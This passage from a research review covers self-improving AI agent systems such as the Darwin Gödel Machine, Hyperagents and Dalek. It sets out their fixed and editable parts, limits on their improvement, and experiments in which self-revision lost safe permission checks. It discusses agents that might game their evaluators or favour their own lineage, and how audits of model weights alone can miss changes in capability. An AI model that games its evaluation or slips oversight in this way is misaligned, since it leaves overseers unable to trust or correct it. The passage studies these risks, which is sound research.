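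The zeros for paper review also exaggerate the improvement. The first agent scored 0 because it gave its answers in the wrong format, while a coin flip would get about half the decisions right. An existing hand-built reviewer scored 0.630, which is a fairer comparison for the hyperagents' 0.710.

Making the procedure editable brought no clear benefit in coding. Hyperagents went from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, while the earlier system went from 14.2% to 30.7%.

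The strongest evidence that the meta agents had become better at making improvements comes from a transfer test. Meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards were frozen and given 50 iterations to produce an agent that could grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The median improvement was 0.630, compared with 0 for the original meta agent. Transferring the evolved meta agent without its task agent gave almost the same result, 0.620. The evolved versions had added ways to track which changes worked and to store notes for later attempts.

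But this advantage mostly disappeared when the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 iterations, systems that started with evolved hyperagents scored 0.640 and those that started from scratch scored 0.610, but the difference was not significant. The evolved procedure saved time, but there is little evidence that it raised the score the system could eventually reach.

### Can an agent choose parents or change its evaluator?

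The hyperagents could not change the evaluator, the tasks, the language model or the number of iterations. In the main experiments, they also could not change how parents were chosen. Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep the runs comparable.

Their rule for choosing parents gives each agent a weight of

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

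where α is the agent's score, m is the average score of the three best agents, and n is the number of working offspring it has. Suppose that m is 0.50. An agent that scores 0.50 and has four offspring has a weight of 0.10. One that scores only 0.40 but has no offspring has a weight of about 0.27, so the system is more likely to choose the weaker agent.

According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine, another successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, instead guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This could favour an agent that performs poorly itself but tends to produce good descendants.

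An agent that could edit the parent-selection rule might find a better one, or it might just give its own lineage more weight and so have offspring without doing the task well. *Hyperagents* reports preliminary results from letting the system modify this rule and presents them as a sign that doing so is feasible. The paper leaves open whether an agent can reliably find a better rule than a carefully designed one. The system was not allowed to change the evaluator.

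Few systems replace their own evaluators without any outside check. Chen and colleagues surveyed self-improvement and found little research on systems that work without human review. They consider the most consequential case to be such a system that also rewrites its own definition of "better". The Red Queen Gödel Machine tests a replaceable evaluator, but its labelled cases still provide an outside check.

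*Dalek* (Xie, 2026) allows more of the system to change. It describes an agent program that contains a description of itself and can build a successor from it. The successor may have new components, new rules for building successors, and even a new runtime, the part that enforces the program's basic rules. The current rules stay fixed while the program builds the successor, and the host computer must keep providing execution, storage and a network connection. A compiler, not the language model that writes the new components, determines which ones are admitted. But a component that compiles may still be useless, so this check cannot replace an evaluator of the work itself.

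### Diminishing returns

If fixed parts limit improvement, removing them might let an agent improve indefinitely. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) give a condition for this, which they call a stationarity dichotomy. An agent's gains must shrink towards zero unless the set of changes it can reach keeps growing.

The mathematics is simple. Suppose quality has a maximum of B and starts at V₀, and each round raises it by a positive amount η. Then

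η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

If quality starts at 0.4 and cannot exceed 1, an agent can make at most 12 gains of 0.05. It could make infinitely many smaller gains, but only if they shrink towards zero. If every round adds at least 0.05, quality will eventually pass any fixed maximum.

The researchers apply this to a frozen language model with an editable scaffold. They assume that rewriting the scaffold can make new changes possible. For example, an agent might write a script that tests one part of a program in isolation, then use it to check fixes that it could not check before. They also assume that the frozen model sets an ultimate limit on quality, whatever the scaffold. Under these assumptions, progress must eventually level off, but it may speed up first. An auditor who checks only whether the model has changed could therefore miss a large change in what the agent can do.

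Growth in the reachable set is necessary for escape but not sufficient, since an agent could keep writing new tools that each help less than the last. The researchers proved the algebra with a computer proof checker, but the proof does not verify either assumption. They propose testing the first assumption by holding the model fixed, adding scaffold features one at a time, and measuring both the gain per round and the number of tasks the agent can solve when given many tries. They have not run this experiment.

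Their existing data show diminishing returns but don't establish the cause. On 55 real software problems, the gain from each further round of revision fell towards zero. Successive commits also changed less code in 401 development sessions, but the same was true of 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools.

A benchmark with a maximum of 100% cannot show whether the reachable set keeps growing, because progress on it must level off either way. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise to 50.0% on SWE-bench is therefore compatible with either possibility. Distinguishing them would require tasks that keep getting harder, or some other measure without a fixed maximum.

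### Rewriting the scaffold or using more computation

A simpler way to improve an agent is to use more computation on each task for search, checking or tools. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this test-time scaling. It typically makes no lasting change to the system.

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced some agents that made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one, which is a form of test-time scaling. Part of its gain may therefore come from extra attempts, which people could have added to the first agent in a few lines of code. None of the reduced versions in the table tested this.

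Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Xue and Yang in which a language model designed its own improvement process as it ran. This approach beat two methods with more structure when the model was strong, but did worse than them when the model was medium, which shows that giving an agent more freedom to redesign itself does not always help. The comparison did not include extra attempts, so it does not directly test rewriting against test-time scaling.

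Extra attempts also have limits. Choosing among several agents' answers cannot give a better result than the best agent can produce, and it requires a way to recognise the best answer. Voting can do better if the agents make different mistakes. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested 30 agents based on two models from the same family, and on 23 of the 55 problems, a majority of the agents failed.

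Another option is to use a different model, but the benefit varies in the results of *Darwin Gödel Machine*. On Polyglot, 80 iterations of rewriting raised the score with o3-mini to 30.7%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first agent scored 32.0% before any rewriting, and the evolved scaffold raised that only to 33.3%. On SWE-bench, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not help the first agent, which scored 19.0%, but the evolved agent reached 59.5% with the newer model. How much a frozen model limits an agent therefore depends on how well the scaffold uses the model. These models are old, and the researchers acknowledge that newer ones need less elaborate scaffolds on current coding benchmarks.

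### Why growth can make learning unreliable

Letting the reachable set grow also raises the risk of overfitting. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies a learner that accepts a change only if it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility. If utility rewards a close fit to the available data, the learner may adopt models so flexible that their fit is little evidence of how they will perform on new cases.

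The paper measures flexibility by capacity. For yes-or-no questions, this is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. The family of rules that answer yes to every number above some cut-off has a capacity of 1. Moving the cut-off can give a single number either label, but no cut-off can give yes to 3 and no to 5. A model that can memorise 100 separate answers has a capacity of at least 100 and can fit 100 training examples perfectly even if their labels are random.

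A standard learning guarantee is that some fixed number of examples is enough to learn reliably, whatever source the examples come from. Wang and colleagues prove that this guarantee still holds for a self-modifying learner if and only if a single limit applies to the capacity of every model family the learner can reach.

One proposed gate accepts a change only if it keeps the model within a preset capacity limit and reduces the error on separate validation data by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest likely difference between measured and true error, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting. If ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, the measured error must fall by at least 5 points. The true error then falls by at least 1 point, even if chance makes the old model look 2 points worse than it is and the new one 2 points better. A learner that starts with a 30% error can therefore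 make at most 30 such changes.

In the paper's experiments, learners with this gate accepted a few early changes and then stopped, while those without it kept changing and did worse on new data.

The proof assumes that the examples are independent and come from one unchanging source. Software tasks often violate this assumption because programs and their users change. The proof also covers changes to only one part of the learner at a time, and accounts for the number of examples but not computing time. Learning can still succeed without the guarantee. Large neural networks, for example, often do well on new data even though they could memorise their training examples.

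### Do the two results conflict?

One result requires a limit on capacity and the other requires a growing set of changes, but these are different quantities. A learner could keep adding cut-off rules at 1, 1.1, 1.11 and so on forever, and the set's capacity would stay at 1, so the learner would be no more likely to memorise its data.

The results are also consistent for a learner with limited capacity. Its error cannot fall below zero, so its gains must shrink, as the stationarity dichotomy predicts. The results conflict in practice only if a designer wants both endless gains and a single guarantee that covers them all, because endless gains would probably require ever more complex programs. Designers could raise the capacity limit as they collect more data, which would give each stage its own guarantee, but no fixed amount of data would be enough for every stage.

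A strict gate can also block a lot of improvement. With a success rate near 50% on 60 tasks, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points. A gate that allowed for two standard errors in each of the two scores being compared would require a gain of more than 26 points. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points on SWE-bench in total, so it could have made at most one gain that large.

Designers can avoid much of this drawback by applying the strict gate only to the agent that people use. The archive can keep weaker agents as starting points, including those whose scores have temporarily fallen.

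### Safe behaviour lost across revisions

The distinction between the program an agent edits and the one people use also matters for safety. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that check permissions before acting. Language models started with a correct version of each program and repeatedly edited it to use fewer resources.

One such program might save the result of a permission check and repeat the check only when the user's access token changes. This takes less computation and passes every initial test. The service might later let one user delegate permission to another. If the first user then loses permission, the second user's token does not change, so the program keeps using the old result. The original program remains correct because it checks permission on every request.

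The researchers introduced a change of this kind into 48 runs that used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions for choosing parents and updating the archive. In 22 of them, the system kept selecting an unsafe program because it had scored well on the old tests, even though the archive also contained a correct program. When the researchers updated the stored scores and continued the search, all 48 runs ended with a correct program on the main tests. On a separate set of tests, five of the 48 programs were not fully correct, and three of those were unsafe.

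The outdated scores caused the problem here, so protecting the archive from the learner would not have helped. The Red Queen Gödel Machine avoids a similar problem by erasing outdated scores.

Which programs the system retested also mattered. In another 72 runs, retesting only the programs chosen for editing left 22 runs with an unsafe program in use at the end. Retesting only the programs chosen for use left no such runs on the main tests and two on the separate set of tests.

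Retesting does not help if the system keeps running a program that fails. When the current program and both proposed replacements failed their tests, keeping the current program never restored safety, while returning to the original version always did. But the original can also become outdated, so it needs retesting too. In an experiment where a change in the rules made every stored program incorrect, the safe choice was to pause until a new program passed.

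Rewriting still helped with these precautions in place. In the main experiment, systems that fully tested each program, or returned to an earlier one that passed the current tests, ended with correct programs that cost over 43% less to run, excluding the cost of testing. However, the tasks had clear rules about permission, which made unsafe actions easier to detect than in most work.

### What each system can change

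The systems differ mainly in how much of the improvement process they can rewrite.

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The program that improves other programs | The language model |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and workflow | The language model, the benchmark, the archive rules, the choice of parents and the prompt that asks for improvements |
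| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The measure based on an agent's descendants |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the procedure that produces modifications | The language model, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of iterations and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The agents and, between epochs, the evaluator | The evaluator within each epoch and the labelled cases that judge its replacement |
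| Dalek | Its components and, in a successor, its runtime and building rules | The services of the host computer and, while it builds a successor, the current rules |
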